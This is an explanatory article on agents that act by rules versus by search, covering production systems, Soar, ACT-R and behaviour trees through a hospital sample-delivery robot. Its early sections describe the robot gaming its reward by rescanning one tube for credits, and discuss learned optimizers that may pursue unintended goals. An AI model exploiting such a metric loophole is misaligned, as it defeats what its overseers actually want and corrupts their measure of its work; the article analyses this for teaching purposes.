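# Agents that choose actions by following rules instead of searching over outcomes

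## What separates acting by rule from acting by search?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through motors, a screen or some other output. Chess programs, self-driving cars and people are all agents. Every agent has a policy, which maps what it has observed so far to what it does next. Some agents compute this mapping by search. While running, they generate several possible courses of action, predict where each would lead and compare the predictions by some criterion. Rule-following agents do whatever their stored rules specify for the present situation, without using predicted outcomes to choose.

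Search turns up actions that the designers never thought of, including some they would have forbidden. A rule-following agent has fewer actions available, so it is easier to predict but more likely to get stuck when its rules don't fit the situation.

### From reflexes to utilities

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, arrange agent designs in levels, using an automated taxi as the example. The lowest level is the simple reflex agent. Its whole program is to reduce the camera image to a description such as "the car in front is braking", find the first rule whose condition matches, and carry out that rule's action, here "brake". A set of university slides, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, adds that the designer has to rank the rules because several may match at once.

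A slightly more complex agent also keeps a memory. A taxi driver who isn't looking in the mirror can't see the next lane, but still needs to know whether there is a car in it. So the agent keeps track of what it can't see, using information about how traffic moves and what its own actions do (after it changes lanes to the right, for example, there is a gap in the lane it left). This information is a world model, meaning that it can be used to predict the effects of actions. But the agent uses it only to work out the current state of the world, and still chooses its actions by rule. An agent can therefore have a world model without searching.

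Search begins at the third level, with the goal-based agent. At a junction, the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the right choice depends on where the passenger is going. A goal-based agent applies the same information about the effects of its actions to actions it hasn't taken yet, looking for a sequence that ends at the destination. At the top level, a utility-based agent replaces the yes-or-no goal with a number for each outcome, so it can trade speed against safety or weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

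In Russell and Norvig's taxi example, when it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi updates one fact, how well its brakes work, and all the behaviour that depends on braking changes accordingly. For the reflex taxi, someone has to rewrite many rules. Someone also has to rewrite rules when the destination changes, because the reflex taxi's rules for when to turn lead to only one place.

Developers now often train a policy instead of writing it themselves. The result is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. In imitation learning, the network learns from recordings of a demonstrator to act as the demonstrator did in similar situations. A language model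 is a network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. We can't tell from any of these descriptions whether the finished network searches or follows rules.

### A hospital robot

Suppose a robot carries blood samples from a hospital ward to a laboratory. The hospital wants the samples to reach the laboratory, but it counts scans because they are easier to measure. Each time the robot passes a tube under the laboratory's scanner, the computer logs "delivered" and credits the robot with one delivery. A round trip takes ten minutes, so a robot that carries samples earns 6 credits an hour. But the scanner also logs tubes it has already logged, so a robot that stays at the scanner and passes the same tube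 under it every twelve seconds earns 300 credits an hour.

Suppose the robot runs a search program whose criterion is credits in the next hour, and it has just scanned its first tube. The program lists some candidate plans:

- set the tube down and go back for the next one
- wait for instructions
- scan the tube in its gripper again, and keep scanning

The program runs each plan through its world model, which covers the building's layout and how the scanner works. Fetching scores 6, waiting 0 and rescanning 300. The program compares the scores and chooses rescanning because it scores highest.

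Rescanning is a loophole, a way to raise the score while defeating its purpose. The robot chose it without malfunctioning or having anything like bad intent, since no step of the calculation refers to patients or to what the scans are for. It was enough that rescanning was among the candidate actions, the model predicted that the scanner logs repeats, and the criterion was the scan count. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the robot would have gone back to the ward.

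Now give the same robot five rules instead:

- If at the laboratory holding a new tube, scan it and set it down.
- If at the laboratory with an empty gripper, drive to the ward.
- If at the ward with an empty gripper and a tube waiting, pick it up.
- If holding a new tube anywhere else, drive down the main corridor to the laboratory.
- If something stands in the way, stop. (This rule outranks the others.)

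When the robot arrives with a tube, the first rule applies, and the robot scans the tube and sets it down. Its gripper is now empty, so the second rule applies and sends it back to the ward. It earns 6 credits an hour indefinitely. No part of its program predicts credits, so it never calculates the figure of 300 and has no temptation to resist. It could still rescan a tube by accident, for example if a technician put an old tube back in its gripper and the robot's test for "new" was poor. But it has no procedure that favours rescanning because rescanning scores well.

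So far the rules look better. Now suppose the hospital repairs the scanner so that repeats no longer count. A searching robot would then turn to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the closest trick that the repair failed to cover. Assume for now that there is none, so honest delivery is the best plan for either robot. Suppose somebody then leaves a bed across the main corridor.

The searching robot adds the bed to its model and evaluates its options again. As long as the bed stays, the main corridor and waiting both score 0. A detour by the service lift scores 4, with a round trip of fifteen minutes. The robot takes the lift, although nobody told it to. The rule-following robot drives up to the bed and stops. It stays there with the tube of blood until someone moves the bed, because it has no rule for using the lift.

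The searching robot chose both the detour and the rescanning trick because each scored highest among the options it compared, so it is hard to keep the detour while getting rid of the trick. A designer can try to avoid this problem by combining rules with search, for instance by letting the fourth rule call a route planner. The planner would search over paths and find the lift, but it would not propose rescanning because it would compare travel times rather than credits. Such a robot uses rules to decide what to do and search to decide how to get there. Many real systems are mixed in this way, and it is useful to ask which decisions the search covers and what criterion it uses.

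### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

One possible way to define the two kinds of agent is by what they do when circumstances change. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagines a rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If the rat starts six steps away and its behaviour is rote, it will take three steps and paw at the air. According to the essay, if it walks all six and presses the lever, that is a reason to treat the rat as an agent with a goal, and a stronger one if it also finds its way round obstacles.

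A slightly better rule passes the first of these tests. A rat following the rule "walk towards the lever until you touch it, then press" can reach the lever from six steps away or sixty without predicting anything. Changed situations are the natural place to look for flexible behaviour, which is evidence of search but not the same thing as search.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs rather than on how it behaves. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching, among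 possible ways of closing a bottle.

In a sense, every system maximises something, including the bottle cap. For any system, we can define a function that gives 1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. The system maximises that function in every situation. The rule-following robot maximises "behave like this robot", even while it stands in front of the bed. But as Hubinger and colleagues point out, learning that a bottle cap optimises for behaving like a bottle cap is neither interesting nor useful. The function only copies the behaviour, so nobody could have used it to predict the behaviour in advance.

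Talk of utility can still be informative if we name a utility function beforehand and ask how well it accounts for what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies this by modelling the behaviour that a given utility function would predict, then measuring, roughly, how unlikely it is that a policy's score on that function is an accident. Oddly, a policy that reliably gets the worst possible score can count as just as goal-directed as one that gets the best, since neither result looks like luck. But this still measures only behaviour, so a high value for the hospital robot with "deliver new tubes" as the function would fit either a searcher or a well-written set of rules.

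Rules can also imitate search completely. Suppose we recorded what the searching robot does after every sequence of observations it could ever receive, then replaced its search program with a table of those responses. The new robot would look up its observations and take the listed action without comparing anything, yet it would behave exactly like the old one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended the general point that two systems could match in everything they do, and in everything they would do under other circumstances, and still process information differently. His best-known illustration is a machine that converses by looking up replies in a stored list of all sensible conversations.

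Such a table would be too large to build for any interesting task. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would need about 35^100 entries, a number with 155 digits. A practical rule-following agent must use far fewer conditions, each covering many situations, so its behavior starts to differ from the searcher's.

The table is still instructive, though, because one of its entries is, in effect, "if you are at the laboratory holding a tube already scanned, scan it again". The first version of the scanner will record 300 deliveries an hour for this robot, which only follows rules.

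### Three places where someone or something compares outcomes

The table robot exploits the loophole because outcomes were compared before it was switched on. So checking whether an agent compares outcomes while it runs isn't enough. The comparison may happen in any of three places.

The designer may have compared the outcomes in advance. The person who wrote "if something stands in the way, stop" had pictured a robot running into a patient and preferred that it stop. Russell and Norvig say that the designer of a reflex agent has "precomputed" the correct action for various cases. The robot gets the designer's conclusion without the reasoning behind it. It also benefits from concerns the designer never wrote down, which is why nobody needed a rule against rescanning.

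The search may happen in training. A learning algorithm tries out many versions of a policy, or many small changes to one, and keeps what scores well. The finished policy may compare no options at all, like the bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues give an example from evolution in which a plant isn't trying to achieve anything, but carries out heuristics (rules of thumb that are often right) that evolution selected for their effects. Unlike a human designer, a training process selects only by score. If the score is the hospital's count of scans and the robot happens to scan a tube twice during training, the second scan counts as much as any other.

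Or it may happen while the agent runs, as in the first hospital robot.

These places can stand in for one another to some extent, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of the trade between training and running. They measure selection in bits, where each bit cuts the set of remaining options in half. Training has a total of P bits to spend, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training can spend everything on tuning responses, which gives each situation P/N bits. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a policy that does x bits of searching for itself, whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

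(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the best choice of x is the one that makes this sum largest.

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a policy that does 10 bits of its own searching takes 200 bits. With 10 kinds of situation, pure tuning gives each one 100 bits, which is more than the searching policy's 800/10 + 10 = 90. With 100 kinds of situation, pure tuning gives each one only 10 bits, while the searching policy gives 8 + 10 = 18. The more varied the world, the more useful it is for the agent to compare options after it sees which situation it is in. The paper describes its simplifying assumptions as questionable, and real training doesn't choose x by solving an equation. But the model does show why training might produce a searching policy even if nobody designed it to.

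Once we separate these three places, the case for rule-following agents depends on three questions. Does an agent that compares nothing while it runs avoid exploiting loopholes, and does it still avoid them if training selected its rules for their score? How much capability does it lose, given what happened to the robot in the corridor? And when a trained network performs well with no search program attached, does it contain many rules, or a search that training built into the weights? The last question matters because a system that searches might steadily push the world towards a goal its makers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to do this, though they concede it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient.

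## How does a production system choose its next action?

A production system is a program made up of if-then rules, called production rules, and a list of current facts that the rules read and change. In the 1940s the logician Emil Post studied such rules as pure mathematics, with each rule replacing one string of symbols with another. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used production rules to model human problem-solving. In their model, a person's long-term knowledge is a large stock of rules, and the next step depends on which rule fits the few facts the person has in mind. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell and Simon worked, then wrote programming languages for these systems. One of the best known is OPS5, which developers used in the 1980s to build expert systems, programs that do a human specialist's job.

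### Match, select, act

An OPS5 program keeps its rules in one store, in no particular order, and its current facts in another, called working memory. Each fact is a small record. The hospital robot might have one record for itself (place: ward, gripper: empty) and one for each tube of blood (number: 12, status: waiting).

The "if" part of a rule is a set of patterns, which are partial descriptions of facts. A pattern can contain a variable, so a single rule can cover every tube. It can also be negative, in which case it holds only when no fact fits it. The "then" part adds, changes or removes facts, or sends a command to something outside the program, such as a motor. Forgy (1982), in *Rete*, describes the cycle that the program repeats:

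1. Match: find every rule whose patterns all hold, together with the facts that satisfy them. If two tubes are waiting, the rule for picking up a tube matches twice. The collection of all these matches is the conflict set.
2. Select: choose one match from the conflict set. If the set is empty, halt.
3. Act: carry out the "then" part of the chosen rule, and go back to the first step.

Matching can take most of the running time, and more than nine-tenths of it in some systems that Forgy mentions. XCON, earlier called R1, shows why. It planned the assembly of computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports 772 rules with about six patterns each and a working memory of about 500 facts. Checking every pattern against every fact would take over two million comparisons per cycle. But a typical rule changes only about three facts, so nearly all of these comparisons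 would give the same answer as in the previous cycle.

Forgy's Rete algorithm avoids repeating the same tests every cycle. It turns the patterns into a network of small tests and stores partial matches between cycles. When a new fact arrives, say that tube 13 is waiting, the algorithm passes only this fact through the network. One test checks that the fact is about a tube, and another that its status is "waiting". A third combines it with a stored fact, that the robot is at the ward with an empty gripper, and the algorithm adds the pick-up rule to the conflict set. Rules that need the same test share it. XCON took about 150 milliseconds per cycle, and according to McDermott this time hardly depended on how many rules or facts there were.

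The system makes its choice in the second step, conflict resolution. OPS5 relies mainly on three principles. Refraction removes any match that has already fired on the same facts, so that the program doesn't repeat one step forever. Recency gives priority to matches that involve the newest facts, which keeps the program working on whatever it has just begun. Specificity gives priority to the rule with the more detailed conditions, on the assumption that its author wrote it for this kind of case. All three depend on the current rules and facts, not on predictions of what an action would lead to.

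### Three cycles of the hospital robot

Here are the robot's rules, written for a system like this:

- Pick up: if the robot is at the ward with an empty gripper and a tube is waiting, pick up that tube.
- Drive: if the robot is holding a new tube away from the laboratory, drive to the laboratory.
- Stop: if the robot is holding a new tube away from the laboratory and something is blocking the corridor, switch off the motors.
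- Scan: if the robot is at the laboratory holding a new tube, scan it and set it down.
- Return: if the robot is at the laboratory with an empty gripper, drive to the ward.

Suppose the robot is at the ward with an empty gripper, and a bed has been blocking the corridor since early morning. Tube 12 has been waiting for an hour and tube 13 has just arrived.

In the first cycle only Pick up matches, but it matches twice, once for each tube. Recency selects tube 13 because the fact about tube 13 is newer. Whoever wrote the rules may not have wanted this, since the oldest sample could wait all day on a busy ward.

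In the second cycle the robot is holding tube 13, and both Drive and Stop match. Stop uses every fact that Drive uses, plus the fact about the bed, so specificity selects Stop. The robot switches off its motors.

In the third cycle Drive and Stop still match, because switching off the motors didn't change any fact in their conditions. But Stop has already fired on these same facts, so refraction removes it. Drive hasn't fired yet and is the only match left, so it fires, and the robot starts its motors and drives into the bed.

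Each rule and each principle of conflict resolution looks sensible. The mistake was to assume that a more specific rule replaces a more general one. McDermott describes special-case rules as firing before the ordinary ones and "often instead of" them, but here the special-case rule fired first and the ordinary rule still fired afterward. The programmer can repair the program by adding a negative pattern to Drive, so that it also requires nothing to be blocking the corridor. The third cycle then has an empty conflict set and the program halts, so the programmer also needs a rule that keeps checking whether the bed has gone. A robot that predicted the results of its actions would have foreseen the collision without either repair, and would have avoided it if its criterion counted collisions as bad.

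### XCON and the simulated pilots

XCON took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any missing components and produced diagrams showing technicians where everything went. DEC supported about 420 components for this machine. McDermott divided the job into subtasks, such as assigning power supplies, and wrote about eight rules for each. Almost every rule began by checking that its subtask was the current one, so only a few rules could apply at a time. On 20 sample orders, with 88 components on average, the program fired about 1,050 rules and took about two and a half minutes of computing time per order.

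McDermott says that earlier expert systems typically generated several hypotheses and tested them. XCON, which chose components that had to fit together, mostly did without this kind of search because the facts available at each step were enough to settle that step, and the steps could be ordered so that each decision affected only later ones. The program therefore never had to undo a decision. People often did, especially novices, who made decisions in the wrong order. McDermott suggests that experience with a task supplies the knowledge that makes search unnecessary. XCON's rules contained the conclusions that DEC's experts had drawn from their experience.

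One subtask, fitting circuit boards into boxes, didn't meet these conditions. The boards had to be in close to the best sequence and within limits on space and power. McDermott knew of no way to solve this packing problem without search, except by listing all the answers in a table. XCON built a complete arrangement and checked whether it was acceptable. If it wasn't, XCON relaxed the sequence of the boards or added another box, and tried again. The first arrangement worked on 18 of the 20 sample orders. XCON was therefore a rule-following agent that contained a small search, which tested only whether an arrangement was acceptable.

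In late 1979, six experts examined XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, the program configured all 50 orders correctly. DEC then put it to regular use, and the experts rejected nine of the next 300 or so orders. According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. The page doesn't show how the saving was calculated, so McDermott's counts are better evidence.

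Production systems could also act under time pressure. TacAir-Soar, which had several thousand rules, flew simulated military aircraft and could carry out most of the missions that the United States military flies in fixed-wing planes. It had to communicate with other pilots, accept new orders in flight and pursue several goals at once. In a 48-hour training exercise in 1997, copies of TacAir-Soar flew all of the roughly 700 fixed-wing flights. This shows that the system could run at scale for two days, but the number of flights doesn't measure how well it flew.

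### Soar looks ahead when its rules run out

TacAir-Soar was written in Soar, a cognitive architecture, or general framework for building agents meant to handle many kinds of task. Unlike OPS5, which selects one rule at a time, Soar fires all the matching rules in parallel because, as *Score* (2023) explains, they can only add information to the current picture or suggest what to do. The suggestions concern operators, steps the agent could take, such as "drive down the main corridor". Soar then selects an operator using the preferences the rules have produced, and further rules carry it out.

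If the robot's rules prefer the corridor when it is clear and the lift when it isn't, Soar chooses by following rules alone. But sometimes the rules suggest two operators and give no reason to prefer either, or they contradict each other, or they suggest nothing. Soar treats each of these situations as an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace where the agent tries to resolve the impasse. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) lists what the agent can use there, including planning and memories of earlier episodes.

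Suppose a bed is blocking the corridor, and the robot's rules suggest both waiting and taking the lift, with no preference between them. In the substate, the robot can apply each operator to an imagined copy of the situation. It finds that the tube would still be at the ward ten minutes later if it waited, but would reach the laboratory if it took the lift. The robot can do this without moving because Soar's connections to sensors and motors belong to the top state, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains. The substate returns a preference for the lift, which resolves the impasse.

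The robot is searching while it is in the substate. Whether a Soar agent searches therefore depends on its rules as well as on Soar. An agent whose rules settle every choice never needs to search, while an agent with few rules may search constantly if its author has given it a way to predict outcomes.

Soar then stores the result through chunking. It traces which facts the result depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes. The robot's new rule would be something like "if holding a new tube at the ward and the corridor is blocked, prefer the lift". The next time a bed blocks the corridor, this rule fires, no impasse arises and the robot takes the lift without simulating outcomes. Training a neural network to copy a search algorithm's choices similarly lets the network choose without searching.

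The new rule is only as good as the comparison that produced it. If the criterion had been scan credits, chunking could have stored a preference for rescanning. The rule could also go out of date. If the lift later became too slow, the robot would keep taking it as long as no other rule weighed against it, since no impasse would trigger a new comparison.

Storing results also adds computation, because every new rule adds patterns to match. In test systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules, the computation needed for matching rose in proportion to the number of rules, even with the best algorithms then available. An improved version of Rete removed the main causes of this increase.

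### ACT-R learns which rules have paid off

ACT-R is another cognitive architecture, which psychologists use to model human thinking. Its rules match a small set of buffers, each holding one item, such as the current goal or a fact just retrieved from memory. When several rules match, ACT-R chooses the one with the highest utility, a number attached to each rule. As *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) notes, researchers have proposed several ways to adjust these numbers. A standard one is

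U(n) = U(n−1) + a[R(n) − U(n−1)]

where U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth use, R(n) is the reward that followed this use, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the reward the rule got and its previous utility, and the rule's utility moves a fraction a of the way across this gap.

Suppose the hospital robot has one rule for taking the corridor, with a utility of 2.5, and another for taking the lift, with a utility of 2. When both match, the robot normally takes the corridor because that rule has the higher utility. But ACT-R adds some random variation to the utilities, so one day the robot takes the lift and receives a reward of 7. With a learning rate of 0.2, the lift rule's new utility is 2 + 0.2 × (7 − 2) = 3, and the robot now usually takes the lift. If the lift then breaks down and the next attempt earns 0, the rule's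 utility falls to 3 + 0.2 × (0 − 3) = 2.4, which is again lower than the corridor rule's.

It is debatable whether this counts as comparing predicted outcomes. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* treats a rule's utility as its expected desirability, which sounds like a forecast. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes utilities as "dynamic, learned rule priorities", which sounds more like an adjustable version of specificity or recency. Either way, ACT-R doesn't work out where the lift would take the robot. The robot learned that the lift was broken only by trying it, whereas a searching robot could have used a notice on the lift door to change its plan.

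I would say ACT-R follows rules only in part.

An ACT-R agent can do only what its rules allow, but it chooses between them based on past rewards. If a hospital rewarded its robot for scans and one of the robot's rules allowed a second scan of the same tube, that rule's utility would rise until the robot usually chose it. In an OPS5 system with the same rules, the number of scans would not affect which rule was chosen. This kind of learning only re-ranks ACT-R's existing rules, whereas Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO also wrote new rules and kept those that did well.

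### What happens with thousands of rules?

The main practical objection to production systems is that large sets of rules interact in ways their authors don't foresee. The robot that drove into the bed had only five rules. XCON began with hundreds, and its history contains evidence for and against this objection.

McDermott claimed that refining and extending such a system was "quite easy". When XCON made a mistake, he could usually find the rule responsible, ask an expert what should have happened instead, and add a more specific version of the rule. Side effects were rare and mostly stayed within one subtask. The experts had assured him that he had all the relevant knowledge, but the first version, with fewer than 200 rules about configuring computers, made many mistakes on complex orders. Over the next four months the number of these rules almost tripled. The missing conditions usually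 seemed obvious once somebody pointed them out, but the experts hadn't thought of them until they saw the program make mistakes.

Testing couldn't easily reveal all the gaps. About a third of the rules never fired on any of the 20 sample orders, so an error in one of them could have stayed hidden until an unusual order came in. McDermott also wanted to know how many different rules could fire immediately before or after a given rule, but he found an exact answer "more or less impossible" to work out because it would mean tracing the effects of every possible order.

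After seven years, XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, and DEC's staff were changing about half of them every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

Much of this work arguably came from the task, because DEC kept introducing new products and any program that configured them would have needed new knowledge. According to the Middlesex page, DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. These are fair reasons for choosing rules, but they don't explain why each change became harder to make.

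Another reply is that better organisation can limit how rules interact. Dividing XCON's work into subtasks did this to a considerable extent. McDermott calculated that, of the hundreds of rules in the program, on average at most ten could fire immediately before a given rule and at most eight immediately after it. RIME was a further attempt to make the rules easier to maintain. But limiting which rule can come next doesn't make a run of a thousand steps easy to predict, because even a few possibilities at each step multiply quickly.

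*NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to generate Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. This could help with the slow work of interviewing experts, but somebody would still have to test how the generated rules behave together.

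## How does a behaviour tree choose its next action?

A behaviour tree is a program that arranges an agent's actions and their conditions in a branching diagram, which it works through in a fixed order at regular intervals. The designer sets priorities in advance by putting one branch before another, and anyone who reads the diagram can see which comes first. In a production system like OPS5, by contrast, which rule fires depends on which facts are newest and which rule has the most detailed conditions. Game programmers developed behaviour trees for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists later adopted them.

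### Ticks and return values

Programmers draw the tree with its root at the top. According to *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017), the root sends out a signal called a tick at regular intervals, and the tick travels down from node to node. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns one of three values to the node above it: success if it has achieved its goal, running if it is still working on it, and failure otherwise.

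The nodes at the ends of the branches, called leaves, come in two types:

- An action node sends a command, such as "drive to the ward", and returns running until the action has succeeded or failed.
- A condition node tests whether something is true. It returns success or failure, never running.

The other nodes pass ticks on to the nodes below them, their children:

- A sequence ticks its children from left to right. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running, and returns the same value. It succeeds only if all its children succeed.
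- A fallback also goes from left to right, but stops at the first child that returns success or running. It fails only if all its children fail.
- A parallel node ticks all its children and succeeds when a set number of them have succeeded.
- A decorator has one child and changes how it is ticked or what it returns. For example, it can swap success and failure, or return failure once the child has run for a minute.

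None of these nodes predicts what an action would lead to.

### Two ticks of the hospital robot

Here is a tree for the hospital robot, with each node's first child at the top instead of on the left:

```
Fallback: keep working
├─ Sequence: recharge
│  ├─ Condition: battery below 20%, or on the charger and below 90%
│  └─ Action: drive to the charger and charge
└─ Sequence: deliver
   ├─ Fallback: get a tube
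   │  ├─ Condition: holding a new tube
   │  └─ Action: fetch a tube from the ward
   ├─ Fallback: get to the laboratory
   │  ├─ Condition: at the laboratory
   │  ├─ Action: drive down the main corridor
   │  └─ Action: take the service lift
   └─ Action: scan the tube and set it down
```

Suppose the robot is halfway down the main corridor with tube 12, and its battery is at exactly 20%. The tick goes first to the recharge branch. The battery condition returns failure, so the recharge sequence fails and the root tries its other child. In the delivery branch, "holding a new tube" returns success, so the robot doesn't need to fetch one. "At the laboratory" returns failure, so the tick moves on to "drive down the main corridor", which returns running. The nodes above pass this value up to the root, and the robot keeps driving.

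A moment later the battery drops to 19%. On the next tick the battery condition returns success, the recharge sequence ticks its second child, and the robot turns towards the charger. Because the recharge action returns running, the root does not reach the delivery branch. The robot stops driving to the laboratory because that action no longer receives ticks.

The robot still has tube 12 in its gripper. Once the battery reaches 90%, the recharge branch fails again, "holding a new tube" succeeds, and the delivery continues without any record of the interruption. In the OPS5 version, the rule for stopping could fire only once on the same facts, so the robot drove into the bed. A tree tests its conditions again on every tick, so an urgent branch keeps control for as long as it is needed. But the tree can't take into account that the laboratory may be ten metres away and that a 19% charge may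 be more than enough to get there.

Testing everything again on each tick can also make a robot switch back and forth indefinitely between two actions. Suppose a bed blocks the corridor. The corridor action returns failure, and the robot turns towards the lift. Now its camera no longer shows the bed, so on the next tick the corridor action returns running and the robot turns back. Colledanchise and Ögren describe nodes with memory, which record the children that have already finished and don't tick them again. A fallback with memory would keep the robot on its way to the lift, but the robot would then ignore the corridor even if someone moved the bed.

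### Why programmers moved away from state machines

Before behaviour trees, game programmers mostly used finite state machines. A state machine has a list of states, such as "driving" and "charging", and a list of transitions that specify when to go from one state to another. Ögren and Sprague (2022) point out in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* that N states can have up to N² transitions. A programmer can add charging to the hospital robot's behaviour tree with one new branch, but in a state machine with six existing states, each of the six may need a transition to charging, and charging needs transitions back.

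Colledanchise and Ögren compare transitions in a state machine to the "goto" statement of early programming languages, which jumped to another part of the program with no provision for returning. A node in a behaviour tree works more like a function call, because control always returns to the node above. Whoever writes the node needs to know only whether it has succeeded, not what comes next. Ögren's *Increasing Modularity of UAV Control Systems using Computer Game Behavior Trees* made a similar argument about drone control.

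A tree also makes it easier to see why a robot is doing something. Ögren and Sprague give the example of a robot arm on wheels that is moving towards an object. An operator can read up the tree from that action to see that the robot must be near the object to grip it, and must grip it to bring it to its goal.

But the order of the branches matters. If someone put the delivery branch before the recharge branch, the robot would run its battery flat, because the delivery branch returns running or success as long as there is work to do. Testing the branches separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would be correct on its own.

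State machines can also do some things that a plain tree can't. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, compare designs with and without extra variables that actions can write to and conditions can read. Suppose the robot should alternate between two wards, but its sensors give the same readings after every delivery. A state machine can have a separate state for each ward, but a tree that depends only on current readings will make the same choice every time. The tree can alternate too if an action records the last ward visited and a condition reads that record. According to Ögren and Sprague, trees with such variables can express everything that state machines can. However, a reader then can't understand one branch without knowing which other branches change the variables it uses.

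### What can be proved about a tree

Because every node returns one of three values, we can work out what a whole tree will do from what its parts do. For each node, Ögren and Sprague divide all the situations the robot could be in into a success region S, a failure region F and a running region R. A sequence of two children succeeds where both of them succeed, and fails where the first fails or where the first succeeds and the second fails:

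S₀ = S₁ ∩ S₂

F₀ = F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂)

For a fallback, the failure region is F₁ ∩ F₂, since both children have to fail.

These formulas give the tree's response to each situation, but they don't show whether the robot will ever finish. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018) defines a tree as finite-time successful if, from every starting point in some region, it reaches success within a fixed time and stays inside the region until then. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) gives conditions under which a tree with two finite-time successful children is also finite-time successful. In a sequence, the first child must succeed in exactly the situations from which the second is certain to succeed.

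This condition is easy to break. Suppose the programmer swaps the first two steps of the delivery branch, so that the robot goes to the laboratory before it gets a tube. The robot arrives with an empty gripper and sets off for the ward to fetch one. As soon as it leaves the laboratory, the "at the laboratory" check fails and the next tick sends it back. The robot goes in and out of the doorway until its battery runs low. The swapped tree violates the condition because the second step can't be completed without undoing the first. The original order satisfies the condition, provided that a route is always open and the robot never drops the tube.

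In a fallback, the first child must be certain to succeed wherever it doesn't return failure, and the second must finish in a situation that the first can handle. The robot that kept turning between the corridor and the lift broke the first requirement, because its corridor action returned running while the bed was still there. When both requirements hold, the fallback succeeds from any starting point that either child can handle. Adding a child can therefore make the tree more robust, meaning it can recover from more situations.

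A behaviour tree is safe if the robot, starting from any of a given set of points, never enters a forbidden region. Suppose the forbidden region is a staircase, and the tree is a sequence whose first child is a guard. The guard succeeds when the robot is at least 50 cm from the stairs. If the robot is closer, the guard backs it away. Tests have shown that the guard can do this from 35 cm or more. The second child can be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it moves the robot less than 15 cm between ticks. If the network drives the robot to 40 cm from the stairs, the guard takes over on the next tick and still has enough room to back it away. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* proves this result for any second child whose steps are smaller than the guard's margin.

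In *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*, Colledanchise and Ögren (2014) trace these ideas to older methods in robotics, including subsumption, in which some behaviours can override others, and sequential composition, in which each behaviour brings the robot to a place where the next can begin.

Many real actions succeed only some of the time, so *Performance Analysis of Stochastic Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Marzinotto and Ögren, 2014) calculates a tree's chance of success from an assumed success rate for each action. If the corridor works 95% of the time and the lift 80%, a fallback that tries the second when the first fails should succeed 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently, but a fire alarm might close both.

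All these proofs assume that the leaves behave as specified. If the guard's estimate of the distance to the stairs is wrong, or the robot slides further than expected on a wet floor, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that robot.

### Planning before the tree runs and scoring while it runs

A planner, rather than a programmer, can work out the order of the branches. In backward chaining, the planner starts from a goal, such as "tube 12 is delivered", and looks for an action that would achieve it, such as "scan the tube and set it down". It puts the goal and the action in a fallback, so that the robot acts only if the goal isn't yet met. The action requires the robot to hold the tube and to be at the laboratory, so the planner places these two conditions before the action in a sequence. It then treats each condition as a new goal and continues until the robot has a way to meet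 every condition.

The planner has to predict what actions do, but it does this before the tree runs. If it failed to predict that fetching a tube takes the robot away from the laboratory, for example, it might produce the tree that gets stuck in the doorway. The finished tree only tests conditions. If a nurse delivers tube 12 by hand, the goal condition succeeds on the next tick and the robot skips that job. Colledanchise and Ögren also describe a method that mixes planning with acting, in which the planner extends the tree when a condition fails and no branch can restore it. Other researchers generate trees with evolutionary algorithms, keeping those that score well.

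A utility node works like a fallback, except that it orders its children by score while the tree runs. Each child returns a number, and the node ticks the child with the highest number first. Suppose the hospital robot's recharge branch returns 100 minus the battery percentage, and its delivery branch returns 20 for each waiting tube. With three tubes waiting and the battery at 60%, delivery scores 60 and recharging scores 40, so the node ticks delivery first. With the battery at 30%, recharging scores 70, so the node ticks it first.

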